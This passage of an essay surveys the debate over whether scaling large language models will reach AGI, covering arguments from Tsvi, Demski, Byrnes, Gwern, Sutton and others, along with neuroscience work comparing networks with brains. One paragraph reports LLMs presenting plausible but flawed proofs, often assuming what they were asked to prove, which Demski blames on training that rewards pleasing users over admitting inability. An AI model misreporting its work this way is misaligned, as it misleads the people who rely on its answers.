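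A reader who commented on the exchange suggested a more testable weakness: LLMs were bad at getting things done. Anthropic's Claude had made terrible decisions when running a small vending-machine business, and LLMs struggled to finish a Pokémon game that children complete. The reader said that competent action by AI would raise his probability of a short wait to at least 75%. When pressed, he agreed that he would change his mind if AI could complete realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. By early 2026, the evaluation group METR was estimating about 14 hours for the best model, though its test was running short of hard tasks. So within a year, AI had arguably met the clearest condition that any sceptic in the discussion named.

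### From ignorance to a date

In the last step, Tsvi turns uncertainty into a forecast. He gave a figure of under 4% for the leading companies' current work, and said in the comments that his probability of AGI by the end of 2030 was about 0.5 to 1%. Demski's estimate fell to about 30% during the exchange.

A forecast of only a 1% chance of AGI within five years requires a definite belief that several hard ideas are missing and that they come slowly, because ignorance alone gives a higher figure. If you spread the arrival date evenly over the next hundred years, the first five years get 5%. If you think AGI is equally likely to be 1 to 10 years away or 10 to 100, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, they get about 35%.

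A toy calculation shows how much the timeline depends on the number of missing ideas. Suppose the right kind of idea turns up at random, once every ten years on average. The chance of finding all the missing ideas within five years is then about 39% if one is missing, 9% if two are, and 1.4% if three are. If research went twice as fast, the chance of finding three would rise to about 8%.

Tsvi gives reasons to expect that many ideas are still missing and that researchers will find them slowly. He thinks that most researchers never have an idea of this kind, that even an epochal genius has only several, and that the big companies mostly aren't looking for them. He accepts that AI will speed up the relevant research but doubts that it will more than double the pace. Even so, a probability of 1% for the next few years looks too confident. On the same toy assumptions, a one-in-five chance that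 only one idea is missing would alone contribute almost 8 percentage points. His argument supports a wide spread of dates better than it supports such a small probability.

### Byrnes and the cortex

Byrnes also thinks something is missing, but he expects it to be fairly simple. The cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, consists of around 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the cortex as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and Byrnes thinks it is the main source of human intelligence. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but the theories contradict each other and the simulations based on them are toy models. If any of the theories were correct and complete, he argues, someone could turn it into a program that could see, talk and invent new science. He concludes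 that a powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

Byrnes calls the cortex an existence proof that such an algorithm is possible. The brain's design has to fit in a small genome, yet with that same design people went from the African savannah to farming, computers and rockets. About 8 billion people have this design. Those who want to learn industrial design can do so, and a person who tries a new kind of remote-controlled robot gets much better within hours. Byrnes expects a real AGI to pick up new work similarly, without a separate development project for each job. His test, which no AI came close to passing in 2025, is whether AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

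But showing that one method works doesn't show that another will fail, just as birds gave no reason to think that fixed wings would fail. Byrnes needs a separate argument that LLMs are the wrong class of algorithm, and he says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he won't defend that claim there. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) explains that this is partly because he thinks AGI would be very dangerous and keeps some of his ideas private in case they help someone build it sooner. That may be responsible, but readers can judge only the reasons he has published.

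Byrnes's main published reason is, like Tsvi's, that LLMs get their abilities by imitating human text and may not get far beyond it. For contrast, *Foom & Doom 1* points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without any grammatical language around them. Byrnes is confident that an LLM trained without any grammatical language would never start producing it. He is probably right, but the children differed from an LLM both in how they learned and in having brains that had evolved for language. The example may therefore support Zador's emphasis on inborn structure as much as it supports the claim that the brain has a better learning algorithm.

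### Does reinforcement learning get past imitation?

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't imitate anyone, so it is the obvious objection to Byrnes's view. In mid-2026 he argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) that it changes a model less than people suppose. One piece of evidence is that people can still mostly read the reasoning that models write out. He compares this with a teenager who takes her first number theory class and, many years later, works at the frontier of the subject. Her later notes would be incomprehensible to her younger self. He thinks the models' written reasoning would be just as hard for people to follow if reinforcement learning had changed the models that deeply.

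He also explains how training can produce a dramatic improvement without teaching anything very new. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will solve it about once in 10^20 attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the figure to 95% per step, the model will solve the problem about 36% of the time. The model could already get each step right some of the time, even though the result looks like a new ability. This is a good explanation of what happens inside the model, but it is less helpful to Byrnes as a forecast, because someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do cares mainly that the success rate went from almost nothing to 36%.

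Readers raised two further objections. The first, a familiar one, is that some bits of information matter far more than others. A working learning algorithm fits into about 500 lines of code, whereas facts about pastries and capital cities take up far more space and are much less important. This objection is especially awkward for Byrnes, who believes that the core of intelligence is fairly simple. If it is, a small change to a model could in principle add it. The second objection is that the thinking behind readable notes may still be unfamiliar. Human mathematicians often work from hunches they can't put into words and then write up the result in ordinary notation.

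Byrnes applied the same reasoning to the mathematics that AI had produced by the summer of 2026, mainly its solution to the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand the solution using concepts they already had. He thinks this is more like learning a stranger's name than spending years on a new body of theory. By contrast, AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, overtook centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. He says that reinforcement learning on LLMs isn't doing anything like that, at least not yet. He still holds that there is a kind of "figuring things out" that people can do and LLMs never will.

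### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus share this doubt about LLMs but disagree about what is wrong with them. LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks that text captures too little of the world. He wants systems to learn from video and other sensory data, to predict what will happen next in broad terms rather than in every detail, and to use those predictions to plan. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds such "world models".

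Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks are unreliable on cases that differ too much from their training examples. He wants to combine them with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules, and to build in basic notions such as objects, space and time. His view of what evolution contributed is therefore closer to Zador's than to that of LeCun, who would rather have a system learn as much as possible for itself.

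Recent progress is awkward for LeCun because systems trained largely on text have advanced considerably with little experience of the physical world. Most of that progress, though, has been in fields such as mathematics and programming that exist largely as text. Marcus can point out that LLMs now write and run ordinary programs and that symbolic software checked the Riemann proof. But supporters of scaling regard these tools as an incremental addition to LLMs, so the two sides can accept the same facts and still dispute who was right.

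### Doubt about LLMs doesn't imply a long wait

Some researchers think LLMs will fall short without thinking AGI is far away. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that the next paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, while stressing that nobody knows. He was still giving the same range in mid-2026. In a June 2026 note on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he withdrew the word "plateau". He now says that LLMs may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that matter. He compared them to chess engines, which still aren't going to take over the world even though each new version of Stockfish easily beats the one before.

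His estimate of the compute needed is even more unusual. *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that something like a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, with 1,000 times less compute than LLM training was using in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. Ten of the data-centre chips that were standard in 2023 could do this in a little over three weeks at full speed, which roughly fits his guess that training would take a couple of weeks. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train such an AI, and forecasters could learn almost nothing about when it will arrive from the growth of giant data centres.

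Byrnes also expects very little warning before superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at practically everything. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, getting there will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, or between zero and two years of calendar time. An LLM can look capable early because it borrows from human text. A system that has to work everything out from scratch would look useless for most of its development, and Byrnes thinks that one able to reach human level could keep improving with little extra work. He adds that a computer can run the same mind faster and in many copies.

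A long reply beneath the essay makes a good case for a slower arrival. Somebody will have a clumsy version of a new method, which needs far more compute, before anyone has an efficient one. Because big data centres already exist, developers would probably run the clumsy version at scale and combine it with LLMs, and it would be useful well before the efficient one existed. The reply also points out that the basic recipe for an LLM would fit in a 30-page guide but still took years to get right. It estimates that even in Go, going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play took perhaps 30 to 300 times more compute. These points make a jump within weeks less likely, though a transition of a year or two would still be very fast.

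Other readers object from the opposite direction. They see no particular reason to expect something better within five or ten years if LLMs stall, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for so long without finding its central algorithm. Byrnes replies that AI can change quickly: deep learning was a backwater in 2012, and getting from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 took only five years. But in both examples the field had already found a good method, so they are little evidence of how long it takes to find one.

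When critics said that somebody would already have found a better paradigm if one existed, Byrnes answered that some problems are just hard, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Seventeen months later, AI systems helped to prove it. That doesn't mean they can invent a new paradigm, which is a much less well-defined task and has no proof checker. But Byrnes expected LLMs to help with that search only as other research tools do, like Google and programming software. That now looks like an underestimate, and if LLMs can do more of the searching, his own argument implies a date in the earlier part of his range.

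## Why do others expect scale to be enough?

People who expect scaling to reach general intelligence rely on two different claims. The first is that training a large enough network will find what evolution found, because there is no easier way to do the tasks. The second is that AI can reach general intelligence, or at least start speeding up its own development, without finding evolution's solution. Evidence about brains is relevant mainly to the first claim.

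### The scaling hypothesis

The best-known argument that training at scale is enough dates from 2020, just after OpenAI released GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 but had much the same design, yet it could do in-context learning, which nobody had built in. According to Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture they can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly, they need only train bigger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything at once.

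The explanation is that a network tends to learn whichever method of prediction takes the least space. It can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding, so on a small collection of text it memorises. The internet contains far too many sums for that, and eventually the general method takes less space. Something similar happens in video games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

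Gwern extends this to all of language. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to pin down each character of English. Learning how common each letter is brings that to about 5 bits, and sentences start to make sense at around 2. People get to roughly 0.7 at the same task. The last improvements are tiny on average but hard to make. If a model has to guess between "he" and "she" in a sentence about a woman called Janelle eating ice cream, that adds one bit of error. Over some 70 characters, this is less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice a wrong guess. Keeping track of who is dead, or who is deceiving whom, affects the average even less. So, on this argument, a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what they understand.

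This argument covers what a near-perfect predictor would need, but not whether training can produce one. For years, Gwern found it unconvincing for that reason. He thought there might not be enough text in the world, a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or the architecture might be incapable of abstraction. GPT-3's results changed his mind, although he knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted which abilities would appear at which model size. In a 2022 follow-up, he reported that the scaling curves still hadn't bent.

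The addition example also shows only that a network can be pushed into using a general method, not necessarily the one the brain uses. The closest thing to evidence about learning itself is a remark by Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose team was surprised to see networks learn how to learn. He thought this was bound to happen in any system that has a memory and trains by reinforcement on a series of related tasks. He may well be right, but a critic can accept that training produces some inner learner and still doubt that it will learn as well as a child.

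Gwern contrasts this with a "weak" scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind at the time. Under this hypothesis, researchers must first find the right algorithm for each part of a mammal's brain, and each part will then work better as it grows. Tsvi and Byrnes could accept most of the weak hypothesis.

### The bitter lesson, and its author's doubts

Supporters of scaling also appeal to the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern he had watched for decades, in which built-in expertise helps at first, then stops helping, and is overtaken by a more general method that can use more compute. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest, statistical methods beat systems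 that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that we should build in only methods for discovering things, and that the two that seem to scale without limit are search and learning.

He gives only successful examples and leaves out the general methods that used a lot of compute but failed. Chess also fits the other claim better. The losing researchers complained that people don't play chess by brute search, and they were right, but this didn't affect the result. The lesson is only that methods that scale will win in the end, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular method, such as training LLMs, will scale far enough.

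Many people cite the essay in support of LLMs, but Sutton thinks LLMs are a dead end. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he said that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He argued that they have no real goal, so in ordinary use they get no feedback on whether they said the right thing, and that they don't change when events surprise them. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, which would then be one more approach based on human knowledge that lost. Patel replied that such learning could start with an LLM, which already gets some answers right and so has something to build on, and that this had already worked for olympiad mathematics. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that people who start from human knowledge have always ended up locked into it. He treated mathematics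 as a special case because working out what follows from assumptions is more like planning than like finding out how the world behaves.

Sutton was a little kinder to LLMs in a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They made enormous use of compute by learning from the internet, but the internet is finite and the world is much bigger. He also called it a big mistake to rely on synthetic data (training material that programs generate). Javed, his former student, said that to train a drone to navigate by echoes like a bat, experts would first have to work out what the right data looked like. When the host mentioned self-driving cars that learn mainly in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator. The need for this expert work is a good reason to expect high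 costs, though companies have so far been willing to pay them.

### The brain as a universal learning machine

Gwern points to an idea Jacob Cannell set out in 2015, that the brain is itself a simple learner on a huge scale. Cannell argued that genes supply the brain's learning machinery, a reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that people learn nearly everything else. He was arguing against the view, popular in evolutionary psychology, that the mind consists largely of specialised modules that natural selection shaped for particular tasks.

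His most striking evidence was a 2000 report that neuroscientists had rerouted the nerves from young ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. Cells there developed responses to lines and edges typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see using this rewired cortex, though not as well as usual. Some blind people who navigate by echoes process them largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

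Critics of Cannell replied that the same brain areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and even across species, and that damage to one area can cause a lasting, very specific disability, such as being unable to recognise faces. Cannell thought location could explain much of the pattern, because an area will become visual if it receives signals from the eyes. The ferret experiments are strong evidence that the cortex is flexible, but they are less informative about how much inborn structure helps it learn, especially as the rewired cortex worked less well.

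But even if the cortex were completely uniform, that wouldn't show whether deep learning is on the right track. Byrnes also thinks the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, but he infers that AI lacks it. Cannell inferred that AI was close, because deep learning was doing so well with simple, general procedures and because image networks had learned features like those in visual cortex. To choose between these views, we would need to know whether gradient descent learns as well as the cortex, which the ferret rewiring experiments don't test.

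### Did evolution mostly scale up the primate brain?

Gwern also says that powerful networks are scaled-up weak ones, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. The best evidence for the claim about brains comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *In the Light of Evolution*. Her laboratory counts brain cells by breaking tissue down into a suspension of loose nuclei, which are much easier to count than cells in intact tissue. It found an average of 86 billion neurons in the human brain, about as many as expected in a primate brain of that size. The share of those neurons in the cortex is also ordinary for a mammal.

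| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | Predicted from brain size |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | Predicted from brain size |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 billion | Estimated from skulls |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion | Estimated from skulls |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 billion | Estimated from skulls |
| Modern humans | 86 billion | Counted |

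Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. The two lineages split some six or seven million years ago, about 1% of the time since nervous systems appeared. Supporters of scaling argue that this was too little time for natural selection to produce much new circuitry, so it mostly added more of what primates already had. Energy might explain why other apes didn't evolve as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, or 516 for a human brain. She suggests that our ancestors could get this much energy only once they cooked their food. If so, a shortage of calories held the other apes back, rather than a missing algorithm.

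One problem with neuron counts is that a small genetic change to the wiring, or to how connections strengthen, could matter a great deal without changing the count.

Animals with bigger brains than ours are another difficulty. An elephant's brain is two to three times as heavy as ours, and some whales' brains are four to six times as heavy. In 2013, Herculano-Houzel expected these brains to contain fewer neurons than ours, because in most groups of mammals larger brains pack their neurons less densely. Her team later counted about 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human number, though nearly all were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Counts for the cortex alone fit better, at under 6 billion in the elephant and about 16 billion in people. But in 2014 Mortensen and colleagues estimated 37 billion in the cortex of the long-finned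 pilot whale. Neuron counts therefore can't fully explain human abilities, unless whales are much more intelligent than people have noticed, or have had little use for technology because they lack hands.

Language and culture may also explain much of human intelligence. Patel put this to Sutton with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone how to find, kill and safely eat a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy the last and add small improvements. On that account, accumulated knowledge sets people apart more than brain size does. This weakens the argument from neuron counts but supports optimism about LLMs, which start with a large part of that knowledge. Sutton considered language less important, calling it a "small veneer" and saying that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

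The most serious objection is that, although evolution did scale up the primate brain, it started with a learning algorithm that already worked in monkeys and apes. Herculano-Houzel's own figures show how much the starting design matters. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as large, whereas a primate brain with ten times as many is only about ten times as large. A rodent brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh roughly 30 kilograms. Primate brains could scale up because of their design. The history of the human brain is therefore decent evidence that a good learner can reach human level mainly by growing, but very weak evidence that today's networks are such learners.

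### Raising the ceiling

Abram Demski's case in his dialogue with Tsvi depends much less on brains. He starts from the limit that human text seems to impose on a model trained to imitate it. Training on human preferences raises that limit, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write, though in practice hurried raters lower it again. Training on checkable tasks raises it further, to whatever developers can test. Each time a method reached its limit, the companies found another method.

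Demski had discussed his own new ideas in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, with an LLM and seen its apparent expertise break down. Tsvi asked whether this counted as a test. Demski said it did, and that developers could turn such conversations into a benchmark. That seems optimistic for open-ended research, where good judges may be as scarce as good answers. A higher ceiling on what a method could achieve also doesn't show that training will get close to it.

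### How far could existing knowledge go?

Demski also borrows the idea of the "deductive closure" of human knowledge from someone at a live debate between the two. It means everything that follows from some combination of things people already know. A case from medicine comes close, though its conclusion was a reasonable guess rather than a strict deduction. In the 1980s, some papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood to the fingers, tend to have unusually thick blood, and others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Hardly anyone read both until the information scientist Don Swanson put them together in 1986 and suggested fish oil as a treatment.

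An LLM has read far more than Swanson could and can combine facts step by step. Demski thinks an LLM that could reach the whole closure would beat every human expert at questions that depend on expertise, even if it had none of the creativity Tsvi cares about. He adds an "inductive closure", which includes general rules inferred from examples. In an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, models saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function during training, and could sometimes write out its code.

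Tsvi replied that the experiment shows a model attaching a name to a concept it already has, which he doesn't consider the important part of learning. He accepts that an LLM can combine its concepts in new ways, within limits. But he thinks human concepts, unlike an LLM's, also grow and change to fit new situations.

The closure is a strange upper limit because it includes every result that could be derived, however much work that would take. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the ordinary axioms of mathematics, yet mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. Getting far into the closure usually requires inventing useful intermediate concepts, because blind combination produces far too many possibilities. So a system might need some of the creativity that the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

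### Whack-a-mole with unlimited retries

Another participant objected that Demski had an answer for each weakness of LLMs that Tsvi named, but should expect more that nobody had named yet. Critics of AI safety plans often make the same argument, comparing the plans to whack-a-mole. Demski thinks the argument is much stronger against safety plans. If a very powerful AI is dangerous, the first problem developers miss could be fatal, whereas a researcher who fails to make AI more capable can try again.

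In 2025, for example, Demski found that an LLM asked to prove a new theorem would usually write something plausible that contained a basic error, often because it assumed what it was meant to prove. Newer models made the same errors, but they were harder to spot. Demski blamed training that rewards a model for doing what the user asked over admitting that it can't. A machine check catches errors of this kind, and the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that VentureBeat reported in November 2026 passed one. Such checks have greatly reduced the problem, at least in formal mathematics.

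Tsvi expects this process to produce systems that do more and more tasks without becoming much more creative, because no part of it is directed at creativity. Unlimited retries are also little help in predicting dates. Demski counted two major changes that the companies had made to how they train LLMs, one with ChatGPT in late 2022 and one with reasoning models in late 2024. At one change every two years, people working without much help from AI would make only one or two more by 2030.

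He didn't expect compute to fill the gap either. If the only change before July 2030 was that training runs grew 568 times larger, he saw no more than a 10% chance of an AI that could do almost anything better than people, which is a stricter standard than AGI. Even so, one of the best-known defenders of short timelines in this debate doesn't think enlarging present models is likely to be enough within that time. His forecast depends on better methods, and on AI speeding up their development.

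### Good enough to speed up research

AI doesn't need to be good at everything to help develop its successor. Demski thinks that for decades AI researchers have had more ideas than they could try out. A professor might plan a system that takes several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. Demski asks what would happen if AI that programs reliably cut this to a few weeks. Researchers could test untried ideas from the literature, combine insights from separate papers into one system, and learn much sooner which ones worked. This could begin while AI was still fairly uncreative.

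Tsvi answers that working three times faster on the wrong thing doesn't help. He thinks the missing ideas come from deep familiarity with a problem and a long struggle, so ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many. Demski objects that fields differ. Programmers can often make an algorithm 10 or 100 times faster by finding several modest improvements, and ideas for making AI more capable are easy to test. METR reported in November 2026 that AI was probably already speeding up progress at Anthropic, but we can't tell from a general speed-up whether the research is heading towards what Tsvi thinks is missing.

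The disagreement is about whether the missing pieces are already among existing, half-tested ideas. There is some historical support for Demski's view. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Gwern quotes, said of large neural networks that "the ideas were all there" and that the field had lacked data, compute and the conviction that they would work. But the right neglected idea is much easier to identify after it has succeeded.

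### What the laboratories' leaders say

In 2020, Gwern named Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, among the few people who truly believed in scaling. Their views have since diverged. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, said in February 2026 that he still believed, as he had written in 2017, that a few ingredients such as compute, data and a training goal that scales matter far more than clever techniques. He gave about a 90% chance that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. Sutskever said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was ending and a new age of research was beginning. He thought that training at 100 times the scale would improve models but wouldn't transform what AI can do.

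OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, took a middle position that December. He wanted to push scaling as far as possible because it would at least be a key part of AGI and might be all of it, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. This is close to the weak scaling hypothesis that Gwern had attributed to DeepMind five years earlier.

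All these people know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, and all of them have a financial interest in the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to pay for enormous data centres, and investors are easier to persuade if compute matters most. Among the doubters, Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and would benefit if research mattered more than size. Sutton and Javed have founded a company called Oak Lab to build systems that learn from experience, and Sutton said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that he had been talking to the hosts, who are venture capitalists, about investing. Hassabis's view deserves a little more weight than the others, since Google can afford to scale as far as almost anyone and he still expects to need new ideas.

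## Do trained networks come to resemble brains?

If training a large enough network finds what evolution found, as some supporters of scaling expect, activity inside good networks should look more and more like activity in a brain that receives the same input. Neuroscientists have compared the two for over a decade, mostly for vision. Their results are direct evidence about whether networks and brains converge on the same representations, but it is much more doubtful that they show anything about whether the learning algorithms converge.

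### Measuring the match

The usual measure is brain predictivity, which is how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain responses to the same input. Researchers show a monkey or a person from a hundred to tens of thousands of pictures. In monkeys, they record single cells or small groups of cells with electrodes in the cortex. In people, they mostly use fMRI, which tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue, or sensors outside the skull. They then run the same pictures through the network and record how strongly each unit in a given layer responds. For language models, they use text instead of pictures.

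Nobody knows in advance which units correspond to which brain cell, so the researchers look for a weighted sum of units that reproduces the cell's responses. The prediction is ŷ = Wz + b, where z is the list of unit activities and the fitting procedure chooses W and b. A cell that fires for faces might get high weights on units that respond to eyes and hair. A sum of thousands of units could match a few hundred responses by luck, so the researchers fit the weights on most of the pictures and test them on the rest. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect prediction.

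Even a perfect model couldn't score 1 on raw recordings, because a brain cell doesn't respond identically when the same picture appears twice. Researchers therefore repeat the test pictures, estimate the best score possible given this noise, and divide the network's score by it. If a network scores 0.40 and the best possible score is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.80. This correction varies a lot. In one recent collection of datasets, the average limit was 0.98 for the cleanest electrode recordings and 0.30 for the noisiest recordings made from outside the skull.

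*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) made the method popular. It compared many layered networks and found that the better a network was at categorising objects, the better it predicted the responses of cells in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Later work found that the order of processing matches too, with early layers usually best predicting V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and late layers best predicting IT. These findings raised hopes that engineers would discover how vision works as a by-product of building better AI.

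### Does the match keep improving?

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest recent case for convergence. It compares 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. More capable models matched the brain more closely. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its match was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models, so benchmark scores account for about 79% of the variation among language models and 28% among vision models. In the few model families the researchers followed through training, the match with the brain rose before the benchmark scores did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability.

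That last suggestion goes beyond the evidence. Image networks tend to pick up edges and textures long before they can identify objects, so we would expect an early rise in the match even if the later gains in ability had nothing to do with the brain. For the language result, the people in the scanner looked at pictures, while the language models processed captions for them. A close match suggests that both represent what is in a scene in similar ways, but it isn't evidence that they process language alike. Many of the 36 language models also belong to a few families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so they are far from 36 independent tests.

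Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for vision. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, more accurate networks better predicted cells' responses in monkey IT cortex, and the best of them explained roughly half of the variation in those responses. Beyond that point, the match got worse as accuracy rose. In another set of several hundred networks, 111 recognised objects about as well as people and four did better. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted IT responses no better than a small network from 2019.

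Linsley and his co-authors also asked people to highlight the parts of each photograph that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts that most influenced each network's answer. Here too, the most accurate networks had become less like people. Some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. The researchers conclude that the best networks don't owe their success to "discovering mechanisms honed by evolution".

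If they are right, this is evidence against the view that scale leads to evolution's solution. It counts much less against the view that scale can succeed without that solution, because these networks did reach human accuracy. Linsley's team also found that the drift is reversible. Networks trained to rely on the regions people had highlighted predicted IT significantly better. So the difference seems to come from what the networks were trained on and rewarded for, and gradient descent can find more human-like features when the training favours them.

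### A curve that levels off

The networks in these comparisons usually differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of scale. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained over 600 networks themselves, varying the design and the number of weights and training images. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, then tested those networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. In both studies, the match improved with scale and then levelled off.

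They describe this with the curve

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

Here S is the brain score and X is the amount of compute, training images or weights. As X grows, the negative exponent shrinks the subtracted term towards zero, so S approaches E but never passes it. A sets how far below E small networks start, α sets how fast the gap closes, and λ allows for designs that improve slowly at first.

For compute, the 2024 study dropped the λ term and found S = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16), averaged over four visual areas, with C in units of 10^13 operations. A hundred times more compute roughly halves the remaining gap to 0.48. The study also fitted a curve to behaviour, meaning how closely a network's pattern of confusions between objects matches that of primates, and found S = 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06). The limit of this second curve is a perfect match. The remaining gap is much larger, and a hundred times more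 compute removes only about a quarter of it.

| Operations used in training | Match with brain recordings | Match with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10^19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^21 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10^23 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The figures in the table come from putting these amounts of compute into the two formulas. The larger ones are extrapolations, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. Going from 10^19 to 10^23 operations would add 0.05 to the match with the recordings and 0.26 to the match with behaviour. Networks can apparently become much more like primates in which things they confuse, while their internal activity gets hardly any closer to the brain's.

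In the 2026 study, the levelling-off appeared in all eight datasets. Twelve larger networks that the researchers hadn't used to fit the curves, some of them trained on around two billion images, scored close to the levels the curves predicted. A network's design mattered a lot when training data was scarce but very little when it was plentiful. Training a network partly on brain recordings raised the score slightly, in one case from 0.529 to 0.535, but lowered recognition accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%.

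Linsley's team reported a decline rather than a plateau. Among networks with at least 40% accuracy, Gokce and colleagues found that more accurate ones still matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.67 for those trained on ImageNet. But that range includes networks between 40% and 70% accuracy, where Linsley and colleagues also found improvement, so the correlation doesn't show what happens above 70%. A plateau seems somewhat better supported than a decline, because the twelve larger networks ended up near the same level as the others. Either way, making a good vision network more accurate no longer makes it much more like a brain.

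### How good could the score be?

Scores plateau at around half of the possible maximum, but part of this shortfall comes from the method, because the score depends on how many recordings researchers have for fitting the weighted sums. When Gokce's team used more recordings, the scores rose steadily without any change to the networks. For four of the datasets, the team's fitted curves approached a perfect score, though some did so too slowly for anyone to collect enough recordings to check.

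The correction for noise also omits differences between healthy monkeys, since it allows only for one animal's responses varying from moment to moment. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, therefore propose comparing the network's score with the score from predicting one brain from another. If a network scores 0.54 and a second monkey scores 0.60, the network does 90% as well as the second monkey at predicting the first monkey's responses. They report figures of about 90% for common tests of monkey IT cortex, human fMRI with natural images, and mouse visual cortex.

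By that standard, the plateau in vision may partly mean that the tests have little left to measure. The same paper reports much larger gaps elsewhere. The best models predict activity in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys far less well than another animal's brain does. Since frontal cortex is heavily involved in planning, that gap may be more relevant to general intelligence than a near-match in recognising objects. Most of the good evidence for convergence concerns perception, and people who doubt that deep learning will produce AGI rarely doubt that it can recognise objects.

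### Must hard tasks have similar solutions?

There is also a mathematical reason to expect resemblance. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) start from the idea that harder tasks can be done in fewer ways, so two systems that both succeed at a hard task are likely to be similar inside. They prove versions of this for artificial networks, using two definitions of similarity.

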